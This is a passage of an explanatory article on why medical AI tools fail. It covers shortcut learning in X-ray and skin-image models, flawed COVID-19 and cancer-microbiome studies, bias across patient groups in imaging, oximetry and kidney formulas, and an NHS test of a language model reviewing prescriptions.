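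A clinician would have known that a portable X-ray is a sign of serious illness, because hospitals use portable machines for patients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. A radiologist might also have questioned Mount Sinai's 34.2% pneumonia rate. The software that labelled the hospital's images counted pneumonia whenever a report mentioned it as a possibility, so part of the difference between hospitals came from the labelling.

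The Indiana results are imprecise because only 39 images from that site were labeled as pneumonia. The joint model's AUC there had a 95% confidence interval of 0.745 to 0.885. The models trained at a single site showed no significant drop at Indiana. The study simulated a screening task, and no patient's care depended on these models.

### Chest drains

Most confirmed cases of collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in the ChestXray14 collection already had a chest drain, so a model trained on those images can do well by recognising the drain.

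Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested a research model that reproduced a well-known published one. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs (pneumothorax) it missed had no chest drain, and then marked which cases in the test set had one. The model's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

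Doctors insert a chest drain after diagnosing a collapsed lung, so a patient who has one is already being treated and is usually out of danger. An untreated collapsed lung can kill. If a model learned to detect collapsed lungs from the drain, a hospital using it as an emergency alarm would be relying on it for the patients whose condition it detects least reliably.

The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 probably overstates the effect of the drain, because the collection's labels are also least accurate for untreated cases. Even an excellent model would score badly on images whose labels are often wrong.

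*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds evidence that models use chest drains to detect pneumothorax. In Stanford's CheXpert collection, a pneumothorax model performed differently for men and women, and the two groups also had drains at different rates. When the researchers balanced the data for drains, the difference in performance between the sexes was no longer statistically significant.

### Ink and rulers in skin photographs

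Surgeons often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole before removing it, so the ink is a sign that a doctor was concerned. If a training set contains more ink around melanomas than around harmless moles, a model can learn to treat the ink as a sign of cancer. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* describes an earlier experiment in which a model rated several benign moles as more dangerous when there were markings beside them, and its specificity fell significantly.

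Rulers raise the same concern, since doctors are more likely to measure a lesion that looks worrying. A dermatologist could tell developers which patients tend to have ink or a ruler in their photographs, and the developers could then crop the images or balance the two groups.

Surgical markings may matter less in another task. The researchers who described the experiment were training a model to distinguish invasive melanomas from those confined to the top layer of skin. They kept photographs with markings because every lesion in their collection needed removal, so ink did not obviously separate the two groups. They acknowledged that doctors might still have outlined the thicker, more suspicious tumours more often.

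### The COVID-19 models

In 2020, researchers published hundreds of models for detecting COVID-19 or predicting its course from chest X-rays and CT scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed the papers that appeared between 1 January and 3 October. They found 2,212 studies, kept 415 after a first screening and 62 after a quality check, and judged that none of the models in those 62 was of potential clinical use.

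Most papers that failed the quality check did so because they did not explain the work well enough for anyone to repeat it. The review's 2020 preprint, which included 61 studies, lists the reasons for excluding 215 papers on deep learning, which is machine learning that uses large neural networks. Of these papers, 61% did not adequately describe how the team chose its final model, and 58% did not adequately describe how it prepared the images. Some of the excluded papers came from leading journals, and Roberts and colleagues note that exclusion was not a judgement on whether a model worked. The finding that none was usable applies to the better-documented papers that passed the check.

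Many of these had serious faults. In the preprint's count, 16 of the 61 used the same collection of pneumonia X-rays as their comparison group without COVID-19. Those patients were children aged one to five, while the patients with COVID-19 were adults, so a model could separate the two groups by body size alone.

Suppose the training data contain 500 adults with COVID-19 and 500 small children without it. A model that labels every adult as infected makes no errors in training or on patients held out from the same data. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 adults have COVID-19, it flags all 1,000, so its specificity falls from 100% to zero. A radiologist would immediately recognise a toddler's chest, but a developer who downloads a folder of files called "pneumonia" may never learn the patients' ages. According to the University of Cambridge, which led the review, many of the studies did not involve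 radiologists and clinicians.

Some teams also trained on what the reviewers call Frankenstein datasets, which are public datasets assembled from other collections and released under a new name. The same images could then appear in both the training and the test data without the developers realising it. One paper reported external validation on a dataset that already contained both of the collections used to train its model. The preprint also cites an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the images. A model could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and nearly 1, and it predicted COVID-19 status with an AUC of 0.68.

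The review shows that many models could have learned shortcuts, but not that they did. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) tested this by training models similar to the published ones. Their first dataset took its 408 COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites and all its images without COVID-19 from ChestXray14, so every difference between the sources also separated infected from uninfected patients. In the second dataset, both groups came from hospitals in the Valencia region of Spain, which should have made them more alike.

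The models did well on new images from their own dataset but lost about half of their predictive performance on the other one. This happened in both directions, so even training on the more uniform Spanish data did not prevent it. DeGrave and colleagues also tried simpler models, which might have depended less on shortcuts, but these transferred no better. Because the Spanish positives might have included infected people with normal-looking lungs, the researchers then counted only those in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained.

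They then altered individual images. In one pair, they swapped the left-right markers between the images of a patient with COVID-19 and a patient without it. The uninfected patient's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold, enough to turn a one-in-a-million chance into an even one. Only four of 1,000 swaps of random, same-sized patches had a larger effect. In another image, moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the predicted odds about 700-fold.

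The models had also learned some real signs of COVID-19. When the researchers trained software to make uninfected patients' X-rays look like those of infected patients, it made the lungs more opaque, as the disease does, but it also added markers and changed the edges of the image. They concluded that only a minority of the models' performance came from signs of the disease.

External validation can miss shortcuts that exist at more than one hospital. Technicians usually X-ray patients from back to front, but they X-ray those too ill to stand from front to back, which changes how the image looks. Because this practice is common, a model that uses the front-to-back view as a sign of COVID-19 may keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could recognise the direction of the X-ray in images from new hospitals as well as familiar ones. *Nature Machine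 Intelligence* published their study in 2021 (Allen School, 2021).

Later work suggests that who assembles a dataset may affect which shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast between infected and uninfected patients. It found both in COVIDx, which computer scientists had put together early in the pandemic, and neither in the three collections curated by medical professionals. But one of those three supplied the COVID-19 images for DeGrave and colleagues' Spanish dataset, whose markers and patient positions still misled their models, so a collection without differences in sharpness or contrast can still contain other shortcuts.

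### A cancer signal created by data processing

Shortcuts can also arise after the data leave the hospital. In 2020 Poore and colleagues reported that 33 types of cancer each had a distinctive mix of microbes. They had searched The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of DNA and RNA sequences from tumours, for fragments that did not appear to be human. Models trained on the microbe counts could tell the cancers apart with almost perfect accuracy. They also reported microbial traces in blood, which suggested a new kind of cancer test.

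Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, reanalyzed the sequences and found that most of the microbes reported as linked to cancer were not in the samples. According to the preprint of their paper, there were two errors. The first was in identification, where faults in the reference database and the matching software produced millions of false bacterial findings. Most of the supposedly bacterial sequences were human.

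The second error was in how the original team adjusted the counts. Laboratories process samples differently, so researchers usually transform raw counts to make them comparable. This can create a false signal, as a simplified, invented example shows. Suppose a microbe is absent from every sample, and the procedure adds 0.5 to each count and divides by the number of sequences in the sample, in millions. If each lung sample has 10 million sequences and each stomach sample has 1 million, the missing microbe scores 0.05 in every lung sample and 0.5 in every stomach sample. A model could then use those scores to separate lung from stomach cancer perfectly.

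The procedure in the 2020 study was more elaborate, but Gihawi and colleagues found that it also gave an artificial signature to microbes with no detected sequences. Testing on patients kept out of training would not reveal such a fault if their data had been processed the same way. Checking the raw counts would reveal it, and so would knowledge of microbiology. *Demography-dependent variability in the human tumor mycobiome* (2026) notes that some of the microbes most important to the models had no previous record of living in humans.

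The original team defended its conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation* (2024). It pointed out that another study had confirmed cancer-specific microbes within months, using strictly decontaminated samples from an independent group of patients. It also noted that papers from laboratories around the world had followed. Some of these later papers are weaker support than they appear, because at least a dozen studies reused the 2020 team's counts and inherited its errors. A study of new patients is better evidence, but it can confirm that tumours contain microbes without confirming the 2020 models.

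*Nature* retracted the 2020 paper in 2024. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* (2024) counted the microbes again in 5,734 samples from the same project, using a cleaner database, and found that the earlier counts were often more than 1,000 times too high. The original researchers refined their method in a later study of fungi in tumours and argue that this addresses the criticisms.

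The retraction does not rule out microbes in tumours. *Systematic evaluation of TCGA tumor microbiota reveals context-dependent reliability* (2026) found that many widely reported links between microbes and cancer were probably false leads but that some held up. In laboratory experiments, the bacterium *Streptococcus anginosus* made oral cancer cells grow faster and spread. Separating the real links from the false ones took statistical checks and laboratory work, which a high AUC cannot replace.

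### Do newer image models still take shortcuts?

Recent image models are often foundation models, which developers train on very large collections and then adapt to many tasks. Some learn from X-rays together with radiologists' reports, which could help because a report may describe the lung as well as the drain. But more data alone does not remove a correlation. If most X-rays of collapsed lungs in a collection of 100,000 show drains, most will probably also show them in a collection of ten million from similar hospitals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) states that shortcut learning is not confined to particular model designs and that adding data doesn't necessarily help.

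Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested MedCLIP, a model that learns from images and text, in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*. They kept its image-processing part unchanged and trained simple classifiers on the output to detect collapsed lungs in ChestXray14. The AUC was 0.840 for patients with chest drains and 0.812 for those without, a much smaller gap than the earlier 0.94 and 0.77. They also cite previous work in which six such models all did better on X-rays with chest drains than on those without.

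The smaller gap is encouraging but hard to interpret. Pedersen and colleagues also split the patients without a collapsed lung by drain, so each AUC compares patients who all have a drain or all lack one. A model that only detected drains would score about 0.5 in both groups, so MedCLIP had learned something more. However, these AUCs don't measure how much a drain raises a patient's score relative to someone without one. The drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung were also unreliable. Software had assigned them, and it had missed a drain in three of the five images that the researchers inspected.

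Researchers found further signs of a shortcut by tracking the model's confidence from layer to layer. For collapsed lungs, confidence rose sharply only in the late layers, as it had in earlier experiments on images with a small artificial mark added. This is weak evidence by itself, because a genuine sign of a collapsed lung may also occupy a small part of the image.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers newer systems, including general-purpose models and ones adapted to medicine, and found that good average accuracy could conceal failure on a particular diagnosis. The researchers did not test for shortcuts, but they reproduced their main result on X-rays in which a radiologist had outlined each collapsed lung, so poor labels were an unlikely cause.

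*RoentMod* (2025), named after software that edits chest X-rays to change the disease they show, found that many publicly available models, including foundation models, used signs of one disease as a shortcut to diagnosing another. Models can easily learn such shortcuts because some diseases often occur together. Heart failure, for example, can both enlarge the heart and cause fluid to collect around the lungs, so a model may report fluid partly because the heart is large. Its results can then be wrong for patients who have only one of the two.

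Adding edited images to the training data removed this shortcut. X-rays showing an enlarged heart without fluid may be uncommon in hospital records, but the software can produce as many as a developer wants, which breaks the link between the two findings. The developer still has to decide which links to break, and that requires knowing which findings occur together and which of them doctors need to tell apart.

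## Why do some tools work worse for some groups of patients?

A chest drain or a hospital's metal marker can cause a model to make errors about any patient, but some faults mainly affect one group. A tool may miss more disease in women, or in people with dark skin, while its overall accuracy still looks good. For example, a tool that is right for 90% of the 900 patients in one group and 60% of the 100 patients in another is right for 87% of patients overall.

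| Group | Patients | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 900 | 810 | 90% |
| Smaller | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 870 | 87% |

Suppose a tool is correct for 90% of the 900 patients in one group but only 60% of the 100 patients in another. Its overall accuracy is 87%, so a hospital that sees only that figure has little reason to worry, even though the error rate is four times as high in the smaller group. Training also tends to neglect small groups because they have little effect on overall accuracy. A one-point improvement in the larger group adds nine correct answers, while the smaller group has to improve by nine points to add as many.

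Gaps in accuracy are also hard to measure in small groups. If a tool is right for 60 of 100 patients, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is roughly 50% to 70%. If it is right for six of ten, the interval is about 26% to 88%, which is wide enough to include the tool's overall accuracy.

Three faults could produce the 60%. The training data may contain too few people from the smaller group for the model to learn what the disease looks like in them. A measurement may be less accurate for them, so the model gets worse information about them however many of them are in the data. Or the labels may reflect past differences in care, for example because doctors diagnosed the disease less often in that group. In that case the 60% is also unreliable, because the test labels contain the same mistakes.

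More records from the group can make up for a shortage of examples, but they won't correct a faulty sensor or wrong labels, such as the hiring tool's prejudiced ratings. Jones and colleagues argue that here, too, the data alone may not show which cause is responsible. If clinics in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than clinics elsewhere, the disease will look more advanced in that region's images, and a developer who has only the images might think the difference is biological.

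### Skin tone and unfamiliar diseases

Burlina, Paul and colleagues reported in *AI Progress in Skin Lesion Analysis* (2020) that the pictures of skin lesions they found online came almost exclusively from people with lighter skin. To measure the effect on existing models, Daneshjou and colleagues assembled Diverse Dermatology Images, a set of 656 photographs of skin lesions. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) reports that a biopsy established whether each lesion was cancerous and that the set groups patients by light, medium and dark skin.

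The tested models had lower AUCs on these images than their developers had reported, and both dark skin and uncommon diseases contributed to the drop. The study's preprint, *Disparities in Dermatology AI* (2021), reports that one model, DeepDerm, was trained partly on images from the same sites, so a change of hospital is unlikely to explain its decline. It also reports that another model, ModelDerm, did as well on dark skin as on light skin when the disease was common.

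In the version published in 2022, dermatologists also did worse on dark skin and on uncommon diseases. Dermatologists label many of the collections that developers train on, so some of the few training labels for dark skin are probably wrong. This test avoided that problem because its labels came from biopsies. When the researchers trained the models further on the diverse images, the performance gap between light and dark skin closed, which suggests that a lack of examples caused much of it.

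In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone* (2026), Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues argue that the mix of diseases matters more than skin tone. They took a model trained on cancer-focused collections and trained only a new final step for each test. Its balanced accuracy (the share of correct answers in each category, averaged across categories) was 0.62 on the eight kinds of skin growth in its original training data, where guessing would score about 0.13. It was 0.21 on a seven-category collection made up mostly of rashes, infections and other conditions that are rare in cancer data, where guessing would score about 0.14.

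On Daneshjou's images, by contrast, the best and worst skin-tone groups differed by 0.10 to 0.18, depending on the model. The cancer-trained model did worst on the lightest skin, while a general-purpose model did worst on the darkest.

These figures don't show that the effect of skin tone is small. The skin-tone test had two possible answers and the disease test had seven, so their drops of 0.14 and 0.41 are not on the same scale. Each skin-tone group had only 55 to 77 test images. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that the measured difference between the best and worst of several groups comes out above zero even when a model performs equally well on all of them. The finding about unfamiliar diseases is firmer. Adding thousands of photographs of cancers on dark skin would still leave a model unable to recognise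 eczema on any skin tone.

### A kidney model trained mostly on men

In 2019 Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a model that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. They trained and tested it on past records from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, whose patients were about 94% male, and the model performed worse for women.

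University of Michigan researchers, including Jie Cao, reconstructed parts of an AI model that predicts acute kidney injury to see whether it would work in a more balanced population, according to the university's *An AI model predicting acute kidney injury works*. They tested it on veterans and on patients at a large academic hospital, and it did worse for women in both groups. Updating it with data from the academic hospital largely closed the gap there, but predictions remained worse for women veterans.

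Adding women was therefore not enough. Women veterans may differ from other women in age, in their illnesses or in how their hospitals record care, and a model may have to learn from them specifically. Causes other than the number of women may also contribute, but the comparison could not identify them.

*Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time* describes a newer intensive care model that reached an AUC of about 0.82 to 0.84 in both women and men, so a gap between the sexes is not inevitable. But equal AUCs do not rule out poor calibration, which was part of the problem the Michigan team found in women.

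A model can have too few examples of a disease in one group even when it learns from equal numbers of patients in each group. Healthcare in Europe reports that researchers tested models that diagnose cancer from tissue slides and found that some did worse for one demographic group although the sample sizes were comparable. The researchers suspected that the models became better at diagnosing a cancer in the groups where it was more common. In a hypothetical collection of 500 men and 500 women, a cancer might occur in 50 of the men and five of the women, so the model would have only five examples of that cancer in women to learn from.

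### Oximeters and race-adjusted formulas

Some gaps begin in the measurements, before a model uses them. A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a fingertip and measuring how much the tissue absorbs. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the device tends to overestimate oxygen in people with dark skin. In 2020, Sjoding and colleagues compared pulse oximeter readings with blood samples and found that the device missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in White patients.

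AI tools use results from pulse oximeters and the formulas described below as inputs and labels, although neither is itself AI. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes how errors can reach AI tools this way. Suppose a warning tool treats oxygen below 92% as a sign of danger. A Black patient's true level is 88%, but the oximeter shows 93%, so the tool works as designed and raises no alarm. If the developers also used oximeter readings to decide which patients counted as seriously ill, a test of the tool would record the missing alarm as correct.

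Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. In the studies behind a formula introduced in 2009, Black participants had, on average, higher creatinine than other participants with the same measured kidney function. The formula applied this average difference to every Black patient by multiplying their estimated kidney function by 1.159.

| Result without the multiplier | Result for a Black patient | Cutoff | Effect |
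|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 64 | Below 60 suggests chronic kidney disease | Looks healthy |
| 18 | 21 | 20 or below to start waiting for a transplant in the US | Has to wait |

In 2021 a task force of American kidney specialists recommended a new formula for estimating kidney function that does not use race. Lung tests were also adjusted for race. The standard equations assumed that healthy Black people have smaller lungs than healthy White people, so the same test result counted as closer to normal in a Black patient. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that these equations changed which treatments doctors recommended. The American Thoracic Society has advised using race-neutral equations since 2023.

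Old records still contain kidney results calculated with the adjustment, even though the formula no longer includes it. A model trained on results from before 2021 has learned from numbers that the multiplier raised for Black patients only. If a hospital then gives the model results from the new formula, the same number no longer represents the same kidney function. And if the developers defined kidney disease as a result below 60, the Black patient in the table's first row was labeled healthy in the training data. To find these problems, someone has to know which formula the laboratory used in which year.

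### Underdiagnosis on chest X-rays

Labels that reflect differences in care are the hardest of the three causes to prove, and the best-known dispute about them concerns chest X-rays. In 2021 Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues tested research models on public collections of X-rays and counted how often the models reported no finding for patients who had one on record. According to the summary by Lotfinia and colleagues, this happened more often when patients were female, younger, Black, Hispanic or insured by Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. It happened even more often when patients belonged to two such groups, such as Hispanic women. In a clinic, a false "no finding" could delay care.

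Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker replied in 2022 that the datasets could produce this pattern. Software had generated the labels from radiologists' reports, and the original researchers had split the same datasets into training and test data, so any bias in the labels was present in both. If the labels were less accurate for one group, or the disease was more common in one group, the measured error rates could differ for reasons unrelated to how well the model read the images.

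An invented example shows how much the labels matter. Three groups each have 1,000 patients, 300 of them truly ill. In group B, the software also labeled 60 healthy people as ill because their reports mentioned a disease as a possibility. In group C, doctors never recorded the illness of 100 patients, and the model learned to miss the same people.

| Group | Labelled ill | Flagged by the model | Share missed, by the labels | Share missed, in truth |
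|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 300 | 0% | 0% |
| B | 360 | 300 | 17% | 0% |
| C | 200 | 200 | 0% | 33% |

A study based on the labels would report underdiagnosis in group B, where the model makes no errors, and none in group C, where it misses a third of the ill patients. The objection therefore means that the test could not show whether the models were fair.

Two groups can have the same AUC and still have different error rates if one group's scores are higher overall, because a single threshold then flags more of that group, both ill and well. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a research model that looks for enlarged hearts on X-rays from Stanford. Its AUC was 0.86 for Black patients and 0.85 for White patients. Yet it missed enlarged hearts more often in White patients, catching 43% of them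 compared with 60% in Black patients. Among patients without an enlarged heart, it wrongly flagged 11% of Black patients and 6% of White patients.

Lotfinia and colleagues tested whether this holds generally. They built 117 chest X-ray models from nine existing image networks, gave each model one threshold for all patients, and compared race groups within each of two hospitals. No model had a statistically significant race difference in AUC at either hospital. False alarm rates differed significantly between race groups in 107 models at one hospital, typically by 12 per 100 X-rays without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, typically by six per 100.

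Unequal error rates between races are real and common. The evidence doesn't support the idea that models are much worse at telling sick patients from healthy ones in some races, but a small difference could have gone unnoticed because one hospital's test data included only 515 Black patients and the other's only 325 Asian patients. The labels came mostly from radiologists' reports, so an equal AUC means that the models agree with those reports equally well across races. Finding out which patients the models miss would require a diagnosis that doesn't depend on the original radiologist, such as a later CT scan or a fresh reading by several doctors.

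Part of the difference may come from how technicians take X-rays. Front-to-back X-rays magnify the heart, and Bissoto and colleagues' model detected 46% of enlarged hearts in these images, compared with 59% in back-to-front ones. The gap between men (48%) and women (46%) was far smaller. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Lotter narrowed an underdiagnosis gap between race groups by choosing a separate threshold for each view. Glocker and colleagues reduced some differences in error rates by resampling the test data to account for age, prevalence and the number of patients of each race.

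### Models that recognise race

In 2022 Gichoya and colleagues showed that ordinary image models can learn to identify a patient's self-reported race from X-rays and other scans, which radiologists cannot do. The models could still identify race when the images came from other hospitals or were heavily degraded, and body size and the mix of diseases did not explain this ability. A developer therefore cannot keep race out of an image model simply by leaving it out of the inputs.

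The models in that study were trained to predict race. But Jones and colleagues note that models trained only to detect disease often become able to predict patients' groups as well, because group membership can act as a shortcut to the disease label. Suppose doctors recorded a disease in 10% of White patients and 5% of Black patients, although it was equally common in both. A model that can recognise race from the image will fit those labels better if it gives Black patients lower scores.

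A model can recognise race without using it wrongly. Lotfinia and colleagues repeated their comparison with 299 more models, including some that used networks trained on equal numbers of patients of each race and some that used a network whose internal numbers were random. In all of them, race groups again differed in false alarms but not significantly in AUC. The gap therefore does not seem to depend on how the network learned to read images. Balancing the races in the network's training data didn't remove it, which suggests that it comes from differences in the patients, pictures and labels, although even a random network may carry traces of race.

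### Why corrections do not always hold

Because groups differ at the threshold, Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that developers and hospitals check the threshold for each group before retraining a model. This takes little work, but a separate threshold for each race is a race adjustment. It would apply a group average to each patient, as the kidney formula did, and a hospital would have to know every patient's race to use it. If the cause is the direction of the X-ray, a threshold for each view would address it without using race.

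Corrections can also fail when a model is used at a new hospital. Yang and colleagues (2024) found that corrections could make models for X-rays, skin images and eye scans fair on data like those they had trained on, but the corrected models were not consistently fair on data from elsewhere. A new hospital has different machines and a different mix of patients, so a model's scores shift. Epic's revised sepsis model, for instance, needed a different threshold at each of four health systems. Scores may not shift equally for each group of patients.

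Even within one hospital, a correction has to target a particular measure of fairness, and the measures can conflict. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, depends on how common a disease is. If a tool has the same sensitivity and specificity in two groups, a larger share of its alerts will therefore be false in the group with less disease. No threshold can make all three measures equal across the groups unless the tool is perfect or the disease is equally common in both. German researchers encountered a version of this problem with a model that detects pneumonia. According to AuntMinnieEurope, fairness-aware training reduced the overall disparity between the sexes but widened the gap in sensitivity, because it raised sensitivity more in men than in women.

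It also matters whether a correction narrows the gap by helping the group with worse results or only by harming the other. *FairGen* (2026) describes adding computer-generated medical images to the training data. In one comparison, this raised the AUC for men, the group with worse results, from 0.71 to 0.74, and most of the narrowing came from such gains. But generated images can only supply missing examples. If the problem lies in the labels or the scanner, images generated from the same data will probably reproduce it.

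Jones and colleagues conclude that no correction suits every cause of bias. Some methods prevent a model from using group membership, which may help when a disease only appears rarer in one group because its members had less access to care. They do harm when the disease really does look different between groups, as breast cancer can in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. A fair model may then need the patient's sex as an input, and equal accuracy may not be achievable. *Study shows how to mitigate racial bias in AI* (King's College London, February 2026) likewise reported that understanding the root causes of racial bias could help reduce it in models that outline parts of the heart on MRI scans.

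### Groups that no record names

These comparisons are possible only if someone has recorded which group each patient belongs to. Petersen, Dawood and López-Pérez (2025) report in *Bias and Fairness in Medical Imaging* that most studies of bias in the field look at sex and race, and sometimes age, but pay much less attention to other characteristics. Makers of commercial products often publish even less, and about 91% of the cleared devices that Lin and colleagues studied had no reported assessment of bias. Among the 505 devices with a reported clinical study, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found sex-specific information for 145 and age-specific information for 117.

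Bissoto and colleagues looked for groups of X-rays on which their heart model performed poorly, without defining the groups in advance. Software sorted 22,281 test X-rays into 15 clusters of similar images, and they measured the model's accuracy in each. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by sex, age, race and other recorded details. Many clusters differed mainly in how the image was taken or in whether a tube or pacemaker was visible, and patients' demographic details explained much less.

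The most extreme cluster is partly a product of the method, because the software used the model's own predictions when sorting the images. The model classified nearly everyone in this cluster as ill, so it caught 98% of enlarged hearts but cleared only 2% of the other patients. A cluster of patients with high scores will always show this pattern. The method explains other clusters less easily. Two had images showing tubes or other devices and similar descriptions in the hospital's records, but the model caught 39% of the enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. None of the more than 80 recorded details explained the difference. Bissoto and colleagues suggest that domain experts examine such groups, much as a radiologist discovered the chest-drain problem by looking through a model's mistakes.

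## What do language models get wrong in clinical work?

The tools described so far return a score or a category, and were trained to predict a label that somebody chose, such as cost, death or pneumonia. A large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, instead learns to predict words in huge collections of text. *Bias in Large AI Models for Medicine and Healthcare* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this training requires no hand-made labels. Developers then adapt the model to follow instructions, so a hospital can ask it to review prescriptions, rank emergency patients or draft a note, although nobody chose a label for any of those tasks. Because the model produces text, it can invent a fact, leave one out, or give advice that is correct in general but ignores the patient's situation.

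A language model's advice is also harder to mark than a sepsis alert, which is either right or wrong, because a page of text can contain four sound recommendations and one dangerous one. Examination questions avoid this difficulty because each has one correct option. Language models do very well on them, but part of that success depends on the format. In one experiment, researchers rewrote questions so that the correct answer was "None of the above", and accuracy fell from 85% to 60% in one case, according to Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*. They also cite a review that found that only 5% of studies of language models in health care used real patient data, as their own study did.

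### Medication reviews in the NHS

In the UK's National Health Service (NHS), a medication review checks whether everything a patient takes is still safe and useful. The NHS can't carry out as many reviews as it aims to, so a reliable automatic reviewer would help. A team from the British government's AI unit and several universities tested gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025, on this task. They used past records, and no patient's treatment depended on the results.

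The records came from Cheshire and Merseyside in north-west England. The researchers picked 100 patients whose prescriptions matched a known hazard and 200 whose prescriptions did not, 100 of whom were as complicated as the first group. They then dropped 23 patients because of poor data. For each of the remaining 277, the model read a dated list of diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, reported any problems and proposed a remedy. An experienced clinician marked the answers.

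The model flagged all 206 patients in whom the clinician found a problem that needed action, and 12 of the 71 who had no such problem, for a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 83%. Those figures would be excellent for a warning system, but a doctor also needs to know what is wrong and what to do about it. The model identified every problem correctly in 121 of the 206 patients and proposed the right remedy for 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it correctly did not flag, it was fully correct for 130 of 277 patients, or 47%.

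Even the 100% is probably too high. The clinician saw the model's answer while marking, so may have overlooked problems the model missed. The model's answers also changed when the researchers ran the same records again. From those repeats, they calculated that a typical new run would flag about 199 of the 206 patients with a problem and correctly clear only about 45 of the 71 without one.

The researchers sorted the mistakes by cause and counted 178 failures in 148 patients.

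| Kind of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on uncertain information | 51 | Stopping a specialist's arthritis drug without consulting the specialist |
| Applying a guideline that did not suit the patient | 49 | Restarting four medicines that a very frail 80-year-old woman had stopped nine months earlier |
| Misunderstanding how care is delivered | 30 | Urging insulin for a woman with type 1 diabetes, who must already have been getting it from a hospital |
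| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Mistaking one angina medicine for three different kinds of drug in three patients |
| Choosing the right goal but unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping a woman's contraceptive pill before arranging a replacement |

Of the 178 errors, the 25 factual ones (14%) came from wrong medical knowledge, and the other 153 (86%) were failures to apply knowledge to the patient's circumstances.

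### A correct prescription mistaken for an error

One of the 30 failures about how care is delivered involved a 56-year-old woman who took ramipril, a drug that lowers blood pressure.

1. Her intended dose was 3.75 mg a day. No single tablet contains that amount, so she had prescriptions for a 2.5 mg tablet and a 1.25 mg tablet.
2. Her record therefore listed two active prescriptions for the same drug.
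3. The model treated the second prescription as an accidental duplicate that was giving her too much.
4. It recommended stopping the 1.25 mg tablet.

Following that advice would have cut her dose by a third. The model was right that duplicate prescriptions can be dangerous, but a British pharmacist would have recognised this pair at once as an ordinary way to make up a dose. The researchers had even written in the model's instructions that doctors often prescribe two strengths for this reason. In a similar case, the model recommended that a woman taking 2 mg and 4 mg tablets of perindopril switch to a single 6 mg tablet, which does not exist.

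The perindopril case also shows that errors of fact and errors of context are hard to separate. The researchers counted it as a misunderstanding of practice, although a list of available tablets would have caught it. In another case, the model recommended halving a 68-year-old man's dose of blood thinner because of his kidney result alone. The researchers counted this as a failure to consider the patient, but the model had also misapplied the guideline, which requires a second reason, such as being over 80. Factual errors probably account for more than 14% of the failures, though many cases would have to be reclassified before factual errors became the majority.

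Some of the failures also came from the way the test was set up. The model was told to recommend a specific action and not simply refer the patient to a specialist, and Normand and colleagues acknowledge that this may have encouraged it to act too soon. The instructions also included an example answer containing the words "Stop verapamil immediately". The one failure that a clinician rated as potentially severe was a recommendation to stop verapamil, a heart drug, at once, without finding out why the patient took it. The match may be a coincidence, because verapamil is hazardous for people with heart failure, which this patient had. The model also could not ask questions, look up drugs or read doctors' free-text notes, all of which a human reviewer could normally do.

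The clinician judged that if somebody had followed the bad advice without checking it, 48% of the failures would have caused no harm, 44% mild harm and 7.5% moderate harm. None seemed likely to cause a death. A clinician would normally check the advice. In Kenyan clinics, clinicians who had a language model reviewing their decisions made fewer errors than colleagues who did not. But the NHS model did worst on patients taking many medicines, for whom review matters most. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average score was 0.83 for patients with up to four medicines and 0.65 for those with 15 or more.

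Specialised medical training was less useful than general ability. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.46 on an automated measure, compared with 0.24 for MedGemma 27B, a smaller Google model adapted to medicine, and 0.20 for the ordinary version of that model. The secure computer system that held the records could not run the largest models, so the study does not show how much better they would have done.

### Changing only the patient's identity

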